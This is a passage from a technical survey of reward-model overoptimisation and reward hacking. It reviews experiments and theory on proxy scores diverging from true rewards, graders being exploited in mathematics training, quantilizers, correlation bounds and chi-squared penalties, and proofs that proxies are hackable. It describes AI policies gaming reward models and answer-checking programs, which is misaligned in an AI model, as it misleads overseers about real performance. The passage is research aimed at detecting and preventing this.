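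The results were similar when the team weighted the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The team left tests with actual policy training and with human preferences to future work. Their fits also describe the height of the peak, but a developer deciding when to stop optimising needs to know where the peak occurs. The team located each peak using the gold scores, which a developer with a real product doesn't have.

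### The gold reward is also a learned model

These experiments show one learned model's score diverging from another's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this divergence is informative because a small model imitating a large one is in a similar position to a large model imitating human judgement. Researchers usually make the gold model much bigger than the proxy for this reason. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another.

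Scoring answers with a gold model could bias the results in either direction. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident answers, the policy can exploit that weakness without lowering the gold score, and the experiment will understate the problem. But heavy optimisation produces answers unlike anything in the gold model's training data, so some of the measured fall in the gold score may be the gold model's error.

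One example in Gao and colleagues' paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it selected a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34, as one would expect from overoptimisation. With 30,000 candidates, it selected a description of a pothole, which had a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. By the gold score, this last step was an improvement, and the pothole was a better answer than the sponge. One riddle can't show how often this happens.

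At least one study has tested the effect with human judges. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarise Reddit posts under KL penalties of different strengths, then asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. This is the best evidence that the peak isn't merely an artefact of using a model as the gold standard. However, the study covers only one task and an early reward model, and it gives no formula for human preferences comparable to the fitted gold curves.

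Recent work with human ratings covers only very gentle optimisation. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. Instead of generating new text, they shifted weight towards the items with high proxy scores and tracked the average human rating. For a small divergence K, they derive:

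gain in human rating ≈ A√K + BK

This formula has the same shape as the best-of-N curve of Gao and colleagues, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A depends on the covariance between the proxy and the human ratings, and B depends on how that relationship changes towards high proxy scores. The researchers estimated both from 30% of the items and predicted the curve for the rest. Including B reduced the prediction error by 6% to 34%, although the smallest reduction could be due to chance. They tested the formula up to a divergence of 0.10, which even best-of-2 sampling usually exceeds. A developer can use the formula to tell that gains are levelling off, but not to predict where they will turn into losses.

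Mathematics problems with known answers don't need a gold model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a learned verifier chose among a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, and then began to fall. The paper suggests that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

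*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) repeated this kind of test with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models, each selecting the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers. On the same type of problem, the smallest reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to no selection. The other three, with 2, 3 and 7 billion, raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. On harder competition problems, even the smallest caused no measurable drop in accuracy. So overoptimisation also occurs when answers are checked against an objective standard, but selecting from 8,192 candidates doesn't always cause a net loss. These tests check only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is faulty.

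### When the reward is also the reported metric

All of these experiments have a second score that is not optimised, but many training pipelines do not. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a short program typically extracts the answer from the model's text and compares it with the correct one. The result serves as the reward, and developers may report the average reward as the model's accuracy. That average can rise because the model gets better at mathematics, or only because it writes text that the program is more likely to accept. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an example from contract analysis, where the pass rate on 47 test cases was 100% with exploitation of the grader and 68.1% without it.

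A small 2026 experiment separated the reward from the measurement. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on 100 school mathematics problems and compared three programs for extracting its answers. The lenient program accepted a solution if the correct number appeared anywhere in the text. The second took the last number, and the strict program accepted only a number inside the answer tags specified in the prompt.

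Before training, the researcher applied all three programs to the same 500 solutions and used a language-model judge to identify the answer each solution actually gave. Based on the judge's readings, 28% were correct. The lenient program marked 38% correct, the last-number program 27% and the strict program 9%. The lenient program counted correct numbers that appeared by chance in the working, while the strict program rejected correct answers without tags.

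The researcher then trained a separate copy of the model with each program as its reward. In the strict program's run, accuracy as measured by that program rose from 10% to 27%. The share of solutions in the requested format also rose, from 42% to 89%, which alone would let the program recognise many more correct answers, so the accuracy gain may overstate the improvement in mathematics. The table compares all three runs on two other measures. One applies the last-number program to randomly sampled solutions, and the other applies the judge to solutions the model wrote by always choosing the most probable next token.

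| Program used as the reward | Last-number accuracy, sampled solutions | Judge's accuracy, most probable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.5% | 46% |
| Lenient | 34.3% | 46% |
| Last number | 32.5% | 32% |
| Strict | 28.2% | 48% |

Every run succeeded on the first measure, but none beat the untrained model by more than one problem out of 50 on the second, where training on the last number made the model clearly worse. The measures differ both in how they extract answers and in how the model writes them, so the table can't show which difference matters more.

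In another run, the researcher rewarded only the requested format. The reward rose from 44% to 100%, while last-number accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%. A developer who tracked only the reward would have missed the drop in accuracy.

The study used only one random seed, and the judge's figures are based on 50 test problems, so another seed could easily change the ranking of the three rewards. The disagreement over the 500 untrained solutions is more reliable, because all three programs were given the same text.

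## When a proxy score bounds the principal's loss

Most of the experiments above relied on a gold score. Without one, a developer may still be able to prove that the true reward has risen, or at least that it can't have fallen far. But every such proof relies on some fact about the true reward that the developer can't work out from the proxy score alone.

### Capping harm without trusting the proxy

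A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, offers a guarantee that needs no assumption about the learned reward. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-scoring output it can find. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) lists quantilizers among existing ideas for avoiding reward hacking.

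If q is 1%, each output in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely, and all the others become impossible. No output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected harm can't either. If the reference assistant recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100, even if the learned reward gives dangerous doses the highest scores.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar cap. An output can be selected only if it is among the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times its original probability. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates is therefore a dangerous dose at most once in 100 answers too.

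The cap does not guarantee any benefit, and it can be too loose to be reassuring. A service that gives a million answers a day could still give 10,000 dangerous ones. The cap also depends on the reference policy's rate of harm, which somebody has to measure. For an agent that acts repeatedly, the factors multiply. Fifty quantilized choices with q at 1% could make a particular sequence of actions 100⁵⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy, so the cap is useful for a long task only if the quantilizer chooses among complete plans.

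### Correlation under the reference policy

To prove that the true reward has improved, a developer needs evidence that the proxy is informative. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this by correlation. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The proxy can be wrong by any amount in situations and actions that the reference policy doesn't produce.

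One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. A policy that optimises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still higher than the reference policy's is not reward hacking.

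Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the lowest true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Both rewards first need to be on a standard scale, on which the reference policy's outputs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let E be the new policy's average proxy score on this scale, and X its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Then:

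true improvement ≥ r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(X − E²)

One way to derive this formula is to split the true reward into r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The first part rises by r × E. The remainder is unknown, so the formula covers the worst case, in which the policy has moved towards the outputs where the remainder is lowest. X measures the policy's total movement, E² is the part that raised the proxy score, and X − E² is the part that could have lowered the remainder.

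Suppose the reference assistant answers a dosing question correctly half the time. The reward model gives half of these answers a high score, and 90% of them are right. It gives the other half a low score, and 10% of them are right. The correlation is 0.8. If the assistant learns to give only the high-scoring answers, in the same proportions as before, both E and X are 1, and the formula guarantees a gain of 0.8. The standard deviation of the true reward is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 40 percentage points, which matches the actual rise in accuracy from 50% to 90%.

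Now suppose training settles on a single kind of high-scoring answer, which made up 5% of the reference policy's answers and is always wrong. Every answer still scores high, so E is still 1, but accuracy is zero. A developer who tracked only the proxy score would see no difference between the two policies. The difference shows up in X, which is now 19.

With r at 0.8 and E at 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 at X = 1 and 0.2 at X = 2. It disappears near X = 2.8, and at X = 4 the bound is about −0.24. In general, the formula guarantees an improvement only when X is below E²/(1 − r²). The true reward may still have risen when the bound is negative. In the dosing example, the worst possible accuracy at X = 4 is about 53%, slightly above the reference policy's. The formula gives a lower figure because it covers every true reward with that correlation, including those with a few extreme values.

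An earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues, (E − √((1 − r²)X))/r, guarantees a gain of only 0.5 where the newer one guarantees 0.8. The newer bound guarantees larger gains but doesn't allow any more optimisation, because both bounds reach zero at the same value of X.

For best-of-N sampling, X depends only on N if no scores are tied. It equals (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/4 for small N and N/2 for large N. The table applies the bound with r = 0.8, assuming that the scores of the reference policy's answers follow the same normal distribution for every question. The last column gives the true gain if the remainder is noise unrelated to the score.

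| Candidates (N) | Proxy gain E | Divergence X | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if the remainder is noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.47 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 15.25 | −0.33 | 1.66 |

The guarantee is largest at four or five candidates and disappears at 22. In practice, best-of-N often keeps helping with many more candidates. The learned verifier for school mathematics described earlier kept raising accuracy until it had about 400 solutions to choose from.

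The formula gives no useful guarantee under heavier optimisation. X is never less than exp(K) − 1, where K is the KL divergence, so if K is 10, X is at least 22,000. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy score would have to rise by more than 89 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

A large divergence isn't harmful in itself. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, a policy can move a long way in directions where the proxy is accurate, or a short way towards a nearby exploit. The bound can't distinguish these cases because r summarises the proxy's errors in one number and doesn't show where they occur.

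The bound also gives no guarantee for outputs that the reference policy never produces. Such outputs are rare for language models, which assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text. But if a policy moves towards text that started with a tiny probability, X becomes so large that the bound is useless.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation r below 1, however high, there is a task in which no policy has a bound above zero, even though some policy beats the reference policy on both the proxy and the true reward. In such a task, a developer who insists on a positive bound would keep the reference policy and miss the improvement.

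The comparison with the reference policy is also a limitation, because beating a poor one isn't worth much. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, consider cases where no good reference policy exists. They correct the proxy rather than hold the policy near the reference. To do this, they ask people to compare the two policies' behaviour, and use the answers to change the proxy mainly where it scored bad behaviour too highly.

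### Training with a chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation bound to design a training objective, the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √X. In theory, the penalty's coefficient should be the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a less correlated proxy needs a larger penalty.

This differs from the usual KL penalty both in the divergence it uses and, for an agent that takes many steps, in what it compares. X has to compare the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy ends up in each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares only the policies' choices, one step at a time.

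For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent. For an agent, small changes in its choices can add up. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance of taking an irreversible action at each step, and the new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their choices at each step is only about 0.004. Over 100 steps, though, the chance of having taken the action is 63% under the reference policy and 87% under the new one. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar task to prove that a penalty on step-by-step choices can't in general guarantee an improvement, whichever standard divergence it uses and however the developer scales it.

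They tested the penalties in the traffic setting and four others: a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, a diabetes simulator whose proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health, a chatbot, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

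| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

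Without a penalty, the policy did worse than the reference policy in every setting. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy prevented this. It achieved most of the gain from training on the true reward in the diabetes simulator, but only about a tenth in the pandemic simulator. The diabetes simulator also illustrates the problem with step-by-step penalties. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made choices close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range.

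Most of the benefit in the diabetes simulator came from comparing occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared. For the chatbot, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

These results make all the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each penalty and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. A developer without access to the true reward can't choose the strength this way. For the chatbot, the true reward was a larger reward model, and the team found that enough optimisation could exploit that model as well.

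Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise their own bound in the same five settings. These policies had the best worst-case reward, as expected, since they were trained for it, and their true reward was competitive with the older method's. For a fairer test, the team used the traffic and pandemic simulators, sampling 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation and scoring every policy on all of them. Policies trained on the new bound had a higher average reward and varied less over a wide range of correlations.

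Another version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration, which rules out some implausible worst cases. This version did best when the assumption held, but lost its advantage when the true reward included features the developer had left out.

The main practical difficulty was estimating X. A simulator doesn't supply the occupancy measure directly, so both teams trained a separate neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and calculated X from its outputs. Liu and colleagues found that the older method had trained this network too little, so some policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the network longer made such visits much rarer. Their error bound for the estimate shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. When computing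 rewards, they also excluded runs that reached situations outside the reference policy's range, where the theory gives no guarantee, and reported separately how often such runs occurred.

The other difficulty was choosing r, which Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do. They trained policies with several values and kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. This procedure tunes the method but doesn't measure how good the proxy is. They chose 0.4 for the chatbot. At that correlation, the bound is positive only while X is less than 1.19 times E², so for the bound to stay positive, nearly all of the policy's movement must go into raising the proxy score.

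### Coverage and the cost of searching harder

The principal may care less about beating the reference policy than about how much better the assistant could have been. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives bounds on this regret. They depend on two quantities:

- **The reward error e²** is the average squared difference between the learned reward and the true reward, over the reference policy's answers.
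- **The coverage coefficient C** is the average, over the comparison policy's answers, of the ratio of each answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference policy. This is the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence plus 1.

A convenient comparison policy is the reference policy restricted to its right answers. If the reference policy is right 1% of the time, each right answer becomes 100 times as likely, so C is 100.

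The paper proves that no method of choosing answers can avoid a certain amount of regret in the worst case. For any method, and for C of at least 16, there is a true reward and a reward model with error e² such that:

regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × e²)

If C is 100 and e is 0.1, the right-hand side is ¼ × √(100 × 0.01) = 0.25. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a quarter of the range, even though the reward model's typical error is only a tenth of it.

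For example, suppose two unusual kinds of answer each make up 1% of what the reference policy writes. One kind is always right and the other always wrong, but the reward model scores both at 0.5. All the other answers are worthless, and the reward model correctly scores them at 0. The average squared error is 2% of 0.25, or 0.005, so e is about 0.07. Because the two unusual kinds have the same score, no rule for choosing between them can do better in the worst case than a coin toss, which has a regret of 0.5. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because both kinds still score 0.5.

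In best-of-N sampling, adding candidates can do harm. Suppose 99% of the assistant's answers to a question have a true reward of 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% confidently state dangerous doses. Their true reward is 0, but the reward model scores them 1. Here e is again 0.1. Best-of-N picks a dangerous dose whenever the candidates include one, which happens about 10% of the time with 10 candidates, 63% with 100, and over 99.9% with 1,000.

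The paper's general bound for best-of-N has two parts. If the true reward runs from 0 to 1, the regret is at most a constant times:

C × ln(1/e) / N + e × √N

The first part falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The second part rises, because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely. The average squared error over the chosen answers can therefore be up to N times e², and the typical error up to √N times e. The paper also constructs cases in which the regret grows at about this rate.

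Choosing the best N balances the two parts, but best-of-N still falls short of what is theoretically possible. With C fixed, the unavoidable regret shrinks in proportion to e, while the worst-case regret of best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to e to the power 2/3, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 100 would therefore reduce the unavoidable regret by a factor of 100, but the best-of-N figure by a factor of only about 22. Best-of-N does better when the comparison policy makes no single answer much more likely than the reference policy does. This is a stronger condition than a small C, which limits only the average ratio between the two policies' probabilities.

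The paper proposes an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the amount of sampling from the strength of the optimisation. It aims for a policy of this form:

new probability = old probability × max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The developer chooses β, and λ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The resulting policy maximises the learned reward minus a chi-squared penalty. To approximate it, the algorithm samples N answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through the answers in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts.

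In the dangerous-dose example, setting β to 0.1 gives a λ of 0.801. The multiplier is about 2 for a dangerous dose and 0.99 for an ordinary answer, so dangerous doses rise from 1% to 2% of answers. A larger N brings the algorithm closer to this distribution but doesn't change the distribution itself.

The method works because the multiplier rises linearly with the score. For scores between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely. With a KL penalty of the same strength, the odds of an answer scoring 1 over an answer scoring 0 rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000.

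With β set to e/√C, the worst-case regret of InferenceTimePessimism is within a constant factor of the unavoidable amount. The developer must know both C and e to set β this way. A developer who guesses β still has a guarantee that holds however large N becomes, though it may be weak. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if it started above the guaranteed level.

The experiments compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions with known answers. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is indistinguishable from no change. With the strongest reward model, InferenceTimePessimism raised accuracy by 12.4%, little or no worse than the 13.1% for best-of-N. On harder mathematics, and on the mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge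 test, InferenceTimePessimism usually had the higher average, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The researchers suspect the benefit was small because these answers are either right or wrong. If the comparison policy is the reference policy restricted to right answers, every right answer becomes more likely by the same factor, which is the favourable case for best-of-N. They expect a larger gap on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as whether a whole proof is correct, but didn't test this. They also reported results for the best β, which they could identify only because they had the correct answers.

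### Distances between reward functions

Correlation and coverage describe the proxy only in situations the reference policy reaches. A more ambitious approach compares two reward functions directly to determine how much true reward any policy could lose if a developer optimised one instead of the other.

Subtracting one reward function from another doesn't show how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values but not the ranking. A tiny reward differs very little from its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Adding certain rewards also leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, a robot could earn 5 points for entering a room and lose 5 for leaving it. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, these points cancel out, except for a constant if the robot starts or ends in the room. Adding rewards that cancel in this way, with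 suitable discounting, is called *potential shaping*.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), introduced in 2020, measures the distance between two reward functions, ignoring differences due to scaling and potential shaping. It converts each function to a standard form, then calculates their correlation ρ over a chosen distribution of situations and actions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones, and about 0.32 when ρ is 0.8. Unlike the correlation r above, ρ has to cover every situation and action, including those the reference policy never reaches.

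Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, examine what EPIC guarantees. Suppose the learned reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A. The true reward lost by choosing B is then at most:

a constant × the size of the true reward function × the EPIC distance

The "size" here is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared rewards over all possible combinations of situation, action and next situation. Skalse and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure. Some of those combinations may never occur, and some rewards average out over the random results of an action. Such rewards add to the size of the function without making any policy better or worse. If the size is 1,000 and the best and worst policies differ by only 1, an EPIC distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 10 times the constant. If the constant is 1, the limit is 10, which doesn't rule out even the worst policy.

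They propose that a good distance should have two properties:

- **Soundness:** the loss is at most a constant times the distance times the range of the true reward, meaning the gap between the best and worst policies. A small distance then guarantees a small loss relative to what was at stake.
- **Completeness:** for any two reward functions, some pair of policies exists for which the loss is at least another constant times the distance times that range. A large distance then always reflects a real danger.

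EPIC has neither property. It can even give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. Skalse and colleagues construct a family of distances, called STARC metrics, that have both properties. These metrics also remove reward differences that average out over the possible results of an action, so computing them requires data on how the environment behaves. Any two distances that have both properties differ by at most constant factors.

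These results cover the worst case, so the team also tested how well the distances track regret in practice. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments with 32 situations and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. Measuring size differently raised the STARC figure to 0.873. Such choices mattered more for EPIC's standard form, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination.

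The distance was hard to estimate in a larger environment. Skalse and colleagues took a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target, and compared its true reward with a version that differed only by potential shaping. The correct distance is 0 on a scale that goes up to 2, but the estimate from samples was 0.90. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates are in the right order, so a developer could still use the metric to find which of several learned rewards was closest to the true one. But the regret bound depends on the size of the distance, and an estimate of 0.9 for a perfect reward makes the bound almost useless.

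Calculating any of these distances also requires the true reward function. Nobody has that function for the health service's assistant, and if somebody did, the developers could train on it directly. The distances are useful mainly in theory and in simulations, where researchers choose the true reward themselves. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a STARC metric to study methods that infer what people want from what they do. These methods must assume some link between the two, such as that people usually choose what is best for them. Skalse and Abate found that a very slight error in this assumption can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

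### Checking the assumptions

For a language model that gives a single answer, X requires no outside data. A developer can calculate each answer's probability under the new policy and the reference policy, then average the ratios. But the average is unreliable for long answers because it depends heavily on a few extreme values. If the new policy makes each token 5% more likely than the reference policy does, the ratio for a 500-token answer is about 40 billion.

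Coverage can be measured when someone can check the answers. If 30 of the reference policy's 1,000 answers to a mathematics problem are right, C is about 33 for the policy that gives only right answers. If none are right, the sample puts no upper limit on C. C may be a few thousand, or it may be far larger because the reference policy is practically unable to solve the problem.

The other quantities all depend on the true reward. To estimate r, the health service would have to take a random sample of the reference assistant's answers, find out how each one turned out for the patient, and compare the outcomes with the scores. Each question's scores can have an arbitrary offset, which could distort the correlation, so the service should first subtract each question's average from both the scores and the outcomes. The same outcomes would give the spread of the true reward, which the service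 needs to convert a guaranteed gain of 0.8 standard deviations into patients treated correctly. They would also give e, once the service had converted the learned reward into the principal's units.

A sample of 100 answers leaves considerable uncertainty about the correlation. If the observed correlation is 0.8, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. For a proxy gain of 1, the guarantee would end at an X of about 2 if the true correlation were 0.72, and about 3.9 if it were 0.86.

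Rare disasters are a greater problem because this kind of confidence interval doesn't account for them. Suppose the outcomes of most answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, but one answer in 10,000 causes harm of 100 on the same scale. A sample of 100 answers has a 99% chance of including none of these harmful answers, yet they add about 1 to the variance of the true reward, four times as much as all the other answers. If the learned reward doesn't reflect this harm, the real correlation is about 0.36 instead of the 0.8 in the sample, and the guarantee for a proxy gain of 1 holds only up to an X of about 1.15.

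## When a rising score guarantees nothing

All the guarantees above require a limit, either on how far the policy moves from the reference policy or on how wrong the learned reward can be. Without such a limit, a proxy score can keep rising while the principal gains nothing or loses, even if the learned reward looks reasonable.

### Getting the order right is not enough

Suppose the health service's assistant can answer a dosing question in three ways. The right dose has a true reward of 1, a referral to a pharmacist 0.8 and a wrong dose 0. The learned reward gives them 1, 0.5 and 0, so it ranks them correctly.

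One policy always refers the patient, which earns a true reward of 0.8 and a learned reward of 0.5. Another gives the right dose 65% of the time and a wrong dose 35% of the time, which earns 0.65 on both. Switching from the first to the second raises the learned reward and lowers the true reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the first function but lower on the second, and *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists. The paper proves that when policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

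An unhackable proxy and the true reward must share a best policy and a worst one, which are "always right" and "always wrong" in the dosing example. The key step is to compare a third policy, "always refer", with mixtures of these two. A mixture that gives the right dose 80% of the time earns the same true reward as "always refer", but a 50% mixture earns the same proxy reward. Any mixture between 50% and 80% therefore scores higher than "always refer" on the proxy but lower on true reward. To rule this out, the two percentages must be equal for every policy, which makes the proxy the same as the true reward except for its zero point and unit.

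For an agent that acts over many steps, the proof applies similar reasoning to how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best score, or only policies that almost always take the same action in a given situation. This is because both sets leave room to adjust the action probabilities slightly in every direction.

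A finite list of policies weakens the result. If the assistant must always give the same kind of answer, it has only three policies, and the learned reward ranks them correctly. The paper proves that any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently allows an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. Gradually changing the true reward until two policies are about to swap order produces such a proxy. It scores those two policies equally, which doesn't reverse the true reward's ranking.

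One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot makes a fixed choice to clean or skip each room. It becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, then gets a higher proxy score than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, even though the owner would prefer the second robot.

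The definition is arguably too strict, as its authors acknowledge. It counts a pair of policies even if training would never move from one to the other, and even if the loss is tiny. In the dosing example, a policy that fully maximised the learned reward would always give the right dose. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't imply that harm will occur. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies isn't realistic for a language model, because its probabilities can take almost any value, so in practice developers have to limit the optimisation instead.

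### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which fully optimising a proxy does harm. In its model, the world has several attributes, and the principal wants more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy counts only some. When the proxy is a learned reward, the attributes it leaves out include anything labellers can't see.

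The paper's example is a recommendation feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The developers measure only revenue and quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the feed starts out diverse and healthy but earns little.

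| | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Diversity and well-being have to end at 0, because if either were higher, the system could raise the proxy score again by moving resources from it to revenue.

The paper's main theorem adds a condition called compactness. Roughly, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or bring the true reward below any given level. Then, for any level of true reward, one state has the highest proxy score among those that reach that level within the resource limit. The system can raise the score further by taking from an attribute the proxy omits, unless that attribute is already at its minimum. If the minimum is low enough, full optimisation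 therefore ends with true reward below the chosen level.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, first because it is too weak. The theorem also needs a sufficiently low minimum, and real minimums may not be low. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can fall below 0, and resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. Compactness holds wherever the world starts, but the total falls from 6 to 4.25 if it starts at 3 and 3, and rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at 2 and 2.

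Neth also argues that the condition is too strong. It never holds when there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet proxies can fail in such worlds too. Squeezing the true reward onto a scale from 0 to 1 would violate compactness without changing which states are better than others.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state with the highest true reward, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Full optimisation of the proxy then misses the best outcome.
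- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every affordable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Full optimisation then leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Full optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum, and the condition is that this would be worse than the present. The substantive question is whether the condition holds in a given case, but a proxy can fail even when it doesn't. A feed with no diversity could still reach a total of 17.3, above the starting 16, and the same is true of a feed with no well-being. Actual Balance therefore does not hold for the feed, yet full optimisation still lowers the true reward to 14.1.

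None of these theorems establishes when the decline begins, and the feed improved a great deal before it got worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes constant, or letting the principal replace the proxy as conditions change. Neth objects that both remedies require measuring the omitted attributes, which were often omitted because nobody could measure them. A more modest remedy is to stop optimizing the proxy when the true reward starts to fall. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that is hard to detect if the damage is delayed or could have other causes.

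Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* without a list of attributes. They give conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Designing an objective that avoids this would take an impractical amount of information about what the principal wants. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

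### Means mistaken for ends

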